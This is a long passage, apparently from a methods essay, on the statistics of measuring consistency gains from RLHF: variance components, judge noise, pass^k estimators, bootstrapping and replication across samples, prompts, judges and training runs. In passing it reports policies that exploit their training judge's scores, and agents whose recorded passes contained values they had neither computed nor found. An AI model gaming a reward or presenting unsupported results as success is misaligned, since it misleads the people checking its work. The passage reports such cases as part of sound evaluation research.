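The intraclass correlation turns the split into one number:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_R^2}$$

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between the quality of two responses to the same prompt. It is 1 when all responses to a prompt are equally good, and 0 when two responses to the same prompt are no more alike in quality than responses to different prompts. In the example, it is 2.0/3.0, or 0.67.

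*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation next to accuracy. It describes two agents that each answer 73% of questions correctly, one with an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. The first mostly fails on the same questions each time, while the second fails unpredictably. Pass-or-fail results that average 73% have a total variance of 0.197, so the within-question variance is 0.067 for the first agent and 0.138 for the second.

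The intraclass correlation is less suitable for comparing a model before and after training, because it also depends on how much the prompts differ. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and other tools. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.63. They interpret this as a large gain in consistency. But these figures imply that the within-question variance was higher for GPT-5, at about 0.09, than for GPT-4o, at about 0.04, because GPT-4o failed nearly every time.

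The intraclass correlation can also fall when quality becomes more even both within and between prompts. Suppose RLHF lowers the within-prompt variance from 1.0 to 0.7 and halves the between-prompt variance, from 2.0 to 1.0, by raising quality on the worst prompts. The correlation then falls from 0.67 to 0.59.

The formula also needs the corrected between-prompt variance. Mustahsan and colleagues use the raw variance of the question averages, which still includes some within-question noise. This noise is negligible with 64 attempts per question, but they used only eight for one expensive agent. With eight attempts, an agent for which all questions are equally hard would score about 0.11 instead of 0.

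A standard deviation pooled over prompts mixes between-prompt and within-prompt variance, as Meta's plot of scores did, so it can hide a real gain in consistency. In the example, the pooled variance of quality is 3.0, with 2.0 from between prompts and 1.0 from within them. If training lowers the within-prompt variance to 0.7, the pooled standard deviation falls by only 5%, from 1.73 to 1.64. If the between-prompt variance also rises to 2.3, the pooled standard deviation doesn't change.

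### Judge noise

Suppose RLHF lowers the true within-prompt variance from 1.0 to 0.7, a fall of 30%, and each judgement adds noise with a variance of 0.6. An evaluator who collects one judgement per response sees the variance fall from 1.6 to 1.3, or 19%. Averaging three judgements per response cuts the noise variance to 0.2, and the observed fall becomes 25%. Subtracting an estimate of the noise variance from both measurements gives a fall of 30% on average.

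The noise has to be estimated separately for each policy, because judges may disagree less about the trained policy's cleaner answers. If the noise variance then falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the observed variance falls from 1.6 to 1.4 even if the spread of quality hasn't changed.

Some judges are much noisier than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored responses to 29 questions 50 times each. Noise made up about 42% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 23% in GPT-4.1-mini's. Newer models can be much steadier. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three models ten times each to predict how 340 people had answered two survey questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between repeats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash reached at least 0.97 on both questions, while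 GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. The same kind of check works for a judge, although predicting survey answers is a different task from grading.

Agreement coefficients are easy to misread because they depend on how much the judged items vary. If the variance of the judge's noise stays at 0.6 while the variance in real quality within a prompt falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the share of total variance that reflects real quality falls from 63% to 54%. The judge then seems less reliable, although only the responses have changed. Huang and Lee found a related effect. In 23 comparisons, a change to the prompt raised a model's agreement with the real respondents, but in eight of them its squared error also rose. Agreement improved in those eight because the predictions had become more spread out.

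Asking the same judge again reveals only the part of its error that varies between calls. A judge that overrates rhyme will do so every time, so that error becomes part of the response term. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that with one judge and one wording of the grading instructions, no statistic computed from the data can separate the judge's errors from real differences between responses.

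*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to show that agreement between repeated runs can overstate the reliability of a rating. Three simulated model judges rate 120 answers to one writing task, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each model and wording. Runs with the same model and wording agree closely, at 0.91 to 0.94. But when other models and wordings count as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74. Five runs with the same model and wording raise it to 0.78, while one run from each of three models raises it to 0.87. An evaluator collecting three judgements per response should therefore get them from three different models.

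Different judges can still share a bias. Kishore gave the simulated models, but not the simulated human raters, a preference for longer answers. The models agreed well with the humans by every conventional measure, but the variance between answers was 1.09 in the models' ratings and 0.87 in the humans'. If RLHF makes responses more uniform in length, judges with this bias will rate their quality as more consistent, even if people see no difference. Researchers can check for this by having people rate a sample of the responses and testing whether the gap between model and human ratings grows with length.

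Judges may also use different amounts of the scale. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) recommends two versions of the intraclass correlation for comparing judges, one that counts differences in harshness and one that ignores them. The second is still somewhat affected by how a judge stretches the scale, although the paper describes it as unaffected. If two judges rank responses identically and one uses half the range, it gives 0.8 rather than 1. A judge who uses half the range also reports half the standard deviation, so the same judges should rate both policies.

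### How many prompts and responses

If quality is normally distributed and every prompt has the same within-prompt variance, the standard error of the estimated variance, as a share of the variance itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{I(J-1)}}$$

for I prompts with J responses each. Fifty prompts with two responses each give √(2/50), or 20%. Two hundred prompts with five responses each give √(2/800), or 5%.

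Comparing two policies takes more data than describing one. For an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall at the usual 5% significance level, I(J − 1) must be about 250 for each policy, for example 125 prompts with three responses each. If judge noise shrinks the measured fall to 19%, I(J − 1) must be about 730. Subtracting the noise corrects the estimate but doesn't restore the lost precision.

The best way to divide a fixed number of responses depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For average quality, more prompts are better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard statistical guide to such tests, gives the variance of an average over I prompts with J responses each as

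$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_P^2+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{J}\right)$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, but adding responses per prompt shrinks only the second. For a fixed number of responses, though, using fewer prompts gives a more precise estimate of within-prompt variance. With 400 responses, the relative standard error of that estimate is 10% for 200 prompts and 8% for 80. With 400 prompts, within-prompt variance can't be estimated because each prompt has only one response.

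Miller also warns against treating repeated responses as responses to new prompts. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show why with a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 for the average pass rate, instead of the correct 0.073. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although another formula in their paper separates the two variances.

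Giving both policies the same prompts makes the comparison of averages much more precise, because differences in difficulty largely cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference is significant. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain can be even larger when both models come from the same starting checkpoint, as they do before and after RLHF. For one such pair, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of problems was only about a sixth of that from the randomness of the answers.

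### Why to resample whole prompts

The formula for the standard error of a variance gives too low a figure when a few prompts account for most of the variance. Suppose 10% of prompts have a within-prompt variance of 10 and the rest have none. The average is still 1.0, but with 50 prompts and two responses each, the standard error is 76% of that average, while the formula gives 20%. With 200 prompts and five responses each, it is 26%, while the formula gives 5%.

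A bootstrap over whole prompts avoids the assumption. From a set of 200 prompts, the evaluator draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all its responses and judgements from both policies. The evaluator then recalculates the difference in within-prompt variance, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an ordinary average but accepts it for more complicated estimates, and a ratio of two noise-corrected variances is one of those.

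Resampling the responses within each prompt would be a mistake. With two responses per prompt, half the draws would pick the same response twice, which would halve the apparent within-prompt variance.

If prompts come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. Miller found that ignoring this grouping made the standard error on one reading test three times too small. If 1% of prompts cause the worst inconsistency, a random set of 50 prompts will miss all of them 61% of the time, and resampling that set can't add them.

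### Tasks that a policy passes or fails

When a program marks each attempt at a task as a pass or a failure, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. The pass rate on a single task therefore determines how consistent the results are.

Across many tasks, the same average pass rate can come with very different consistency. If μ is the average pass rate, then

$$\text{average within-task variance}=\mu(1-\mu)-\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

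where Var(p) is the variance of pass rates from task to task. For a given average, a policy is more consistent on each task if its pass rates differ more between tasks.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of passing each task, while another always passes 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both pass 60% of attempts on average, but at k = 2 the first model's average pass^k is 36% and the second's is 60%.

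| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every task 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Always passes 60% of tasks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The first model is better if a program can check the answers and try again. The second is better if a failed attempt does damage and users can learn which tasks to give it.

To estimate pass^k from n attempts with c successes, one can count the sets of k attempts that contain only successes and divide by the number of all sets of k:

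$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The matching estimator for pass@k is 1 minus the share of sets that contain only failures. Both are calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks.

Putting the observed pass rate into the formula, as (c/n)^k, gives an estimate that is too high on average, because raising a number to a high power exaggerates upward errors more than downward ones. With 15 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, this plug-in estimate is 0.24, while the unbiased one is 0.19. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, its true pass^20 is 0.36, but the plug-in estimate from 20 attempts averages 0.52.

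### An example with 507 tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark in which each model attempts every task 20 times, which is enough to apply these measures. Its 507 tasks imitate office work such as refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and IT requests. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A program then compares the database with the correct result, and any missing, wrong or extra change counts as a failure.

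| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.75% | 44 (8.7%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but the number of tasks passed on every attempt is more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi-K3 passes nearly every task at least once. The published standard errors imply an average within-task variance of about 0.04 for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.13 for Kimi-K3.

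The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues publish the plug-in estimate. When k equals the number of attempts, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that a model passed every time. For GPT-5.2, the unbiased estimate is 8.7% and the plug-in estimate is 11.75%, about a third higher. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one is zero for any task with a failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Grok-4.3, for instance, has a plug-in estimate of 0.72% although it passed no task on all 20 attempts.

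The published figure for Claude Opus 5 equals the share of tasks it always passed. A plug-in estimate should be higher unless no other task came near 20 successes, so this row may use the unbiased estimate instead. If so, the published table understates Claude Opus 5's lead over Kimi-K3, which is 30 points in the table but 34 by the unbiased estimate.

Some failures come from sources other than the agent's own randomness. A language model plays the customer and phrases its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues also count crashes and connection errors as failures, and one is enough to spoil a run of 20.

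Values of pass^k are comparable only for the same k. In *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 284 software engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of attempts and passed all three attempts on 29.2% of tasks. If every task had the same pass rate, it would have passed all three on about 8% of tasks. The gap between 43.5% and 29.2% is much smaller than Kimi-K3's gap on Thinkingbox, but passing all of three attempts is far easier than passing all of 20.

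### Measures of the worst answers

RLHF is supposed to remove the worst answers, which variance measures only indirectly. A more direct measure is the share of responses graded below a fixed threshold, such as 3 out of 7. The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing the results and use it for both policies. Another direct measure is the lowest decile, the grade that only a tenth of responses fall below. For repeated answers to the same prompt, the evaluator can take the lowest grade among five responses to each prompt and average these grades over prompts.

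Judge noise distorts these measures even more than it distorts variance. Suppose quality is normally distributed, an answer counts as bad if it is at least 1.5 points below average, and training lowers the variance from 1.0 to 0.7 without changing the average. The true share of bad answers falls by nearly half, from 6.7% to 3.6%. If judge noise adds a variance of 0.6, the observed share falls by only a fifth, from 11.8% to 9.4%, and most of the answers graded as bad are decent ones whose grades were lowered by noise.

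To estimate how good the worst responses are, an evaluator can pick the lowest-rated tenth using one judge and then average a different judge's ratings of those responses. If the judges' errors are independent, the first judge's errors won't bias this average, though the group won't be exactly the worst tenth.

Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If 1% of responses are harmful, a sample of 300 independent responses will contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time. Several responses to the same prompt often share a fault, so they provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts.

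Variance can also shrink just because grades cluster near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings that average 4 can have a variance of up to 9, but ratings that average 6.8 can have a variance of at most 1.16. If most answers already get the top grade, checking whether the rest of the improvement is real requires a judge with a finer or stricter scale.

### Different wordings of one request

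To find out whether quality depends on wording, the evaluator words each prompt in several ways and collects several responses to each wording. The model of a rating then includes a term for wording, between the terms for prompt and response. To estimate that term's variance, the evaluator takes the variance of the average grades across wordings of the same prompt and subtracts the part due to chance, because the averages would differ even if wording made no difference. If grades for a single wording have a variance of 0.9 and each average covers three responses, the amount to subtract is 0.9/3 = 0.3.

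Reporting only the worst wording is misleading. With four wordings and three responses to each, the lowest average score will be about 0.56 points below the true average even if the policy treats all four wordings alike.

The versions must also ask for the same thing. Kishore advises fixing what counts as a good answer first, varying only irrelevant features, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. This advice concerns instructions to judges, but it applies equally to users' requests. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote computer tasks so that the instructions stated the criteria for success more explicitly. The share of tasks that a GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Because the new versions added information, this result is useful evidence about vague instructions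 but doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

### Comparing a model before and after RLHF

Decoding settings, especially temperature, can change measured consistency as much as training does. At temperature 0 a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, so its within-prompt variance almost disappears. Miller shows that this variance may reappear as variance between questions. If a model's chance of answering true-or-false questions correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, always taking the more probable answer makes it right every time on half the questions and wrong every time on the other half. The between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and accuracy stays at 50%.

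The effect of deterministic decoding on harder tasks is difficult to predict. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues switched three computer-use agents to it, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose for two agents and fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. The agents still sometimes failed tasks they could do, because the computer environment also varied.

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning, using 20 attempts at each Thinkingbox task. The rewards came from a program, not a reward model. The average pass rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts hardly changed, while the chance of repeated success rose. The standard errors that Li and colleagues report for the same two models imply that the average within-task variance fell by roughly a quarter, from about 0.13 to 0.10. The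 variance pooled over all tasks fell by only 5%, so measuring that alone would have missed most of the gain in consistency.

Comparing individual tasks reveals changes that an average would hide. The observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of these changes are due to chance, but developers can check the 126 tasks for real declines.

For hotel bookings, Milletarì and Kundu report a gain of 9.3 points with a standard error of 1.1. Variation between repeated attempts at the same 104 tasks would alone produce a standard error of that size, so the reported error leaves out uncertainty about whether the gain would carry over to other booking tasks. Resampling whole tasks would include that uncertainty.

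A compact protocol for a comparison before and after RLHF could run as follows:

1. Choose at least 200 prompts that resemble real use and played no part in training the policy or the reward model. Write alternative wordings for some of them.
2. Sample five responses per prompt from the reference policy and five from the trained policy, with the same temperature, length limit and system instructions. Use the settings that users will get.
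3. Have at least two judges rate every response without knowing which policy wrote it. None of them should have supplied rewards or helped to choose the final version of the policy. Ask people to rate a sample of the responses, and check whether the judges favour length.
4. For each policy, report the average rating, the between-prompt variance, the within-prompt variance after subtracting judge noise, and the share of responses below a threshold fixed in advance. For pass-or-fail tasks, report pass@1 and the unbiased pass^k, and state k and the number of attempts.
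5. Put a confidence interval on each difference by resampling whole prompts, together with all their wordings, responses and judgements from both policies.
6. If the budget allows, repeat the training with other random seeds, because the first five steps compare only two particular policies.

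## Which gains survive new samples, prompts, judges and training runs

A measured gain depends on the responses sampled from the policies, the evaluation prompts, the judge and the training run, and it will change if any of these changes. Researchers have mostly studied the size of this variation in training where a program checks the answers, and far less in training with learned reward models.

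### New samples

The easiest test is to have the same policies answer the same prompts again. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, using Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in which scripts grade each result as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time, so a single run could have counted each of the other 12 as a success or a failure.

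Anyone who picks out the good results from a single run will overrate them. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints from one training run. All have a true pass rate of 60%, and each test has a standard error of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 63% on average, but on a second test its score will on average fall back to 60%, an effect called regression to the mean. The score falls because the developer chose the checkpoint for a high first score that was partly luck, not because the checkpoint got worse.

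Sediqin and colleagues saw this pattern in all five models they tested. Among tasks with a recorded pass and unstable results, later runs scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recorded failures tended to improve, so the average over all tasks hardly changed. The size of the drop is more informative than its direction, which is partly built into the calculation: a task counts as unstable only if some run leaves the band, and a score in the top band can only leave it downwards. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 68 of 180 recorded passes became failures in at least one of five runs.

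Five runs give only a rough idea of stability. A task that a model passes 90% of the time will give mixed results in 41% of five-run sets. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet again on 50 of the 87 tasks, 46% of them were unstable, compared with 25% of the 87 in the first round. That gap is larger than sampling alone would usually produce, though the sample of 50 was stratified rather than simple random.

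Small benchmarks make the problem worse. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested small models that other teams had trained to solve mathematics problems. They varied the random seed used to sample answers and left the trained models alone. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME competition, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and most models' scores had a standard deviation of 3 to 7 points across ten runs. (The text also mentions standard deviations of up to 15 points, but 30 independent answers can't produce more than 9.1, so that figure is probably a range.)

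Several published gains disappeared in this retest. The Open-RS models, trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the model they started from. The original report had claimed gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR still showed a gain, averaging 37.0%, about three standard errors above the starting model. The gain was mainly in reliability. In a related comparison, DeepScaleR led by 9.0 points with one attempt per question, but by only 0.2 points with ten.

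### Temperature and other settings

A gain may also depend on how the evaluator samples responses. Suppose a policy chooses between two one-token answers at temperature 1, and training raises its chance of choosing the right one from 60% to 80%. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the odds, so the chances become 69% and 94%, and the gain grows from 20 points to 25. At temperature 0, both policies always give the right answer, so the gain is zero.

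Evaluation settings can also have large, real effects on scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the temperature, between 0 and 1, moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. Running the same test on different computing clusters changed scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

One recommendation is to find the best temperature for each model and then keep it fixed. This is a fair way to compare two models at their best, but it doesn't show how users are affected if a developer replaces one model with the other and leaves the settings alone. Tuning also introduces regression to the mean. If a developer tries eleven temperatures and reports the highest score, that score partly reflects luck and tends to fall when measured again, so the final comparison needs new samples, and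 preferably new prompts.

### New prompts

Resampling answers to the same prompts can't show whether a gain extends to other prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how evenly models perform across closely related prompts. Its benchmark has 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same skill with different names, layouts or details, so the right answer may differ within a family. Each model answered every question six times.

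The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. They would have averaged about 60% if every answer had been independent with the same success rate. They did better because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

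When one of the twelve best models failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. This was true of between 61% and 85% of such families, depending on the model. A test with one version of each question would therefore miss many of these failures. But the versions were not always equally hard. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions had 11 wrong answers in total.

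These figures don't measure error rates for easy questions in general, because the question set includes only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

Kelly and colleagues compared finished models and did not isolate the effect of RLHF, but their results for successive versions show how a stricter measure can make an improvement look larger. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, accuracy on a single try rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the chance of 16 right answers rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. The second gain is three times as large, but each gain is about four times its standard error, so the second isn't stronger evidence that the newer model is better. It better shows how much the improvement matters to someone who needs every answer to be right.

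Gains more often shrink because developers have trained on prompts similar to those in the test or used the test to make decisions. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated their comparison on the 2025 AIME competition. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning with automatic answer checks.

| Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
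| FastCuRL, 1.5 billion | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% |
| Oat-Zero, 7 billion | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| LIMR, 7 billion | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |

Lower scores in 2025 might only mean that the questions were harder, so the size of the gain is a better guide. The gain vanished for the last two models, while DeepScaleR kept nearly all of its gain. FastCuRL's result is less clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues count its 2025 gain as not significant, but by their own figures it is about 2.3 standard errors, considering only the randomness of the answers. Each competition has 30 questions, so the choice of questions adds uncertainty to every row. Oat-Zero also improved by 15 points on MATH500, a larger set of problems, so its training did more than fit one competition.

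Gains can shrink on new kinds of tasks without disappearing. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, trained agents to diagnose and fix machine-learning code. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a supervised model with 35 billion parameters from 44.4% to 69.2% on tasks that reused the training templates with new data, but only from 41% to 48% on tasks with new data sources or new quantities to predict. The second group had only ten tasks, so the 7-point gain is uncertain.

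The same thing happens when training changes opinions instead of skills. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions in which a chosen share of the answers matched one group's majority view. They used supervised fine-tuning alone or followed it with direct preference optimisation, GRPO or both. When tested on the training questions in their original wording, the models favoured the more common view more strongly than the training data did. On questions left out of training, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and making the data more one-sided than 70–30 had little further effect. A developer who tests only rewordings of training questions would overestimate how far such a change generalises.

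### New judges

A gain in judged quality should also hold under a judge that played no part in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained with judges of 1.7 billion parameters. Every policy eventually got very high scores from its own judge. The researchers then had a far larger model, gpt-oss-120b, grade the responses. On this model's grades, policies trained with judges that don't reason before grading fell to very low scores. Policies trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and fell less, but their scores also declined as training went on.

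Most changes of judge have milder effects. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash both supplied the training reward and measured the result. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses to the same 81 prompts, the original model averaged 0.772 and the trained one 0.795. The gain was smaller than under Gemini because the original model scored higher, while the trained model's average was the same to three decimal places. Because the responses were also new, the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, since the researchers had no separate test set for the checkpoint they selected.

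Human judges often give a smaller win rate than language-model judges, and in one test this was mainly because people called more ties. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports blind comparisons between a model before and after reinforcement learning. The majority of four language-model judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%, while people preferred them in 50.7% and 8.7%. Among the comparisons with a winner, the trained model won 83% according to the language models and 85% according to people. The direction of the gain therefore held up well, but its practical importance looks smaller because people saw no clear difference in about two-fifths of cases. The test was small and the annotators were not experts.

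*QUBRIC* (2026) tests whether gains depend on the judge used during training. Its reward comes from a language model that grades responses against written criteria. The researchers trained policies with three different models as the grader and evaluated all of them with a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three policies were about equally good, and all were substantially better than the supervised model they started from. One judge's peculiar tastes would not easily explain this, though the judges might share some. The original evaluation judge had been retired, so the researchers had to regrade every model, including the starting one. Comparing new grades with old ones would have confused a change of judge with a change in quality.

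A judge can also give different verdicts when it grades the same answers again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Consistency varied with what the judges rated, and all of them were unreliable at rating fluency. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, GPT-4o Mini graded the same answers ten times. The resulting margins were small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) acknowledges that some of the instability it attributes to models may come from the judge.

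*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people, because a consistent judge can still be biased.

Automatic graders need checking too. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the benchmark's own grading code on saved results, between two and nine recorded passes per model failed. They also flagged one of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes and ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 for containing correct values that the agent had neither computed nor found in its inputs. Of 84 recorded passes on tasks that all five models had repeated, only 19 survived re-grading, the check for unsupported values, a check for false claims of success, and repetition.

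### New training runs

Even a gain that holds for new responses, prompts and judges may be due to chance in one training run. Researchers rarely test this because of the cost. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that most of its results come from a single model because evaluating a model many times costs much less than training it again. Shen, Chen and colleagues apparently also trained only one policy per reward model in their experiment with contrasting pairs.

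Changing only the random seed can shift a model's score by several points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which sets some of the initial weights and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the best and the worst was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

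They describe training variation as about twice the usual evaluation error, but this compares a range of 7.7 points with a margin of ±3.4. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviations are 4.4 points for training and 1.7 for the choice of questions, a ratio of 2.5. Three runs are too few to estimate this ratio precisely, since the 95% interval for the training standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. If 4.4 is correct, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and a 3.2-point difference would take about 40.

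One effect on accuracy held up across 15 separately trained models. A second phase of training on answers without reasoning changed accuracy by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008). Some behaviour was much steadier than accuracy. All three models trained with the same recipe reasoned in Greek, at similar length. But the share of their answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%, so a user would have noticed a large difference in consistency between them.

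Results from reinforcement learning are just as mixed. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing either a full set of tests or only tests with short inputs. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two supervised starting points for a model that answers questions about images. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an assistant to decide when to join a conversation, and tested whether an extra reward would make its decisions depend more on its written reasoning. The table shows averages over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives each difference divided by its standard error, treating the ± figures in *MLToolBench* as standard deviations.

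| Experiment | First setting | Second setting | Standard errors apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: tasks solved, two training methods | 68.7% (0.6) | 47.9% (1.0) | 31 |
| Zheng and colleagues: programs too slow or memory-hungry, short or all tests | 17.3% (1.3) | 8.7% (0.9) | 9.4 |
| *PRIOR*: questions answered correctly, two starting points | 69.58% (0.19) | 67.47% (1.08) | 3.3 |
| Mendi and Bent: dependence on reasoning, with or without the extra reward | 0.084 (0.024) | 0.029 (0.091) | 1.0 |

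With only three runs on each side, a difference must be about three to four standard errors, rather than two, to be significant at the usual level. The first two results easily meet this threshold. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the models solved about the same share of problems overall, 61.7% and 61.6%, so the tests changed how programs failed much more reliably than how often they succeeded. The *PRIOR* result is borderline. The first starting point led in all three runs, but a test that allows for the unequal spread gives a p-value of about 0.07. *What Broke & Why* warns that one seed is not enough to support a two-point gain from reinforcement learning, and even three may not be enough.

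Mendi and Bent's result shows how a single training run can mislead. They cut the model's reasoning short, or replaced it with neutral filler, and measured how often its decision changed in each case. Without the extra reward, the difference between the two rates was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs. Each figure was statistically significant across test items, so teams that each did only one run could have confidently reported contradictory findings. Testing more items would have made each team more confident without resolving the disagreement. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons between rewards should count training runs, not test items, as the sample.

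None of these experiments used a reward model fitted to human preferences. With RLHF, two things can vary between runs, because the reward model and the policy both depend on random seeds. If a team trains M reward models and K policies on each, the variance of the average gain due to training is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{reward}}^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2}{MK}$$

where the two variances describe how much the gain changes when the team refits the reward model or retrains the policy. Training ten policies on one reward model shrinks only the second term. Training one policy on each of ten reward models shrinks both, for the price of nine more reward models, which usually cost much less than policies. Banerjee and colleagues' rewritten paper came closest to this, though with weak reward models. Such a design measures the total variation but can't show which of the two stages caused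 it.

The results from automatic checks probably understate the variation in RLHF, because a program that compares answers doesn't change from run to run. But they can't show by how much, and the Greek study shows that large variation can arise before any reward is used.

### One comparison through all four

Suppose a team samples five responses to each of 200 prompts before and after RLHF. A judge finds that the share of poor responses has fallen from 20% to 12%, a gain of 8 points. Suppose also that the team knows how much the result would vary from each source:

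- Within a prompt, the variance of whether a response is poor averages 0.10 before training and 0.07 after. With 1,000 responses from each policy, this adds 1.7 squared percentage points to the variance of the gain.
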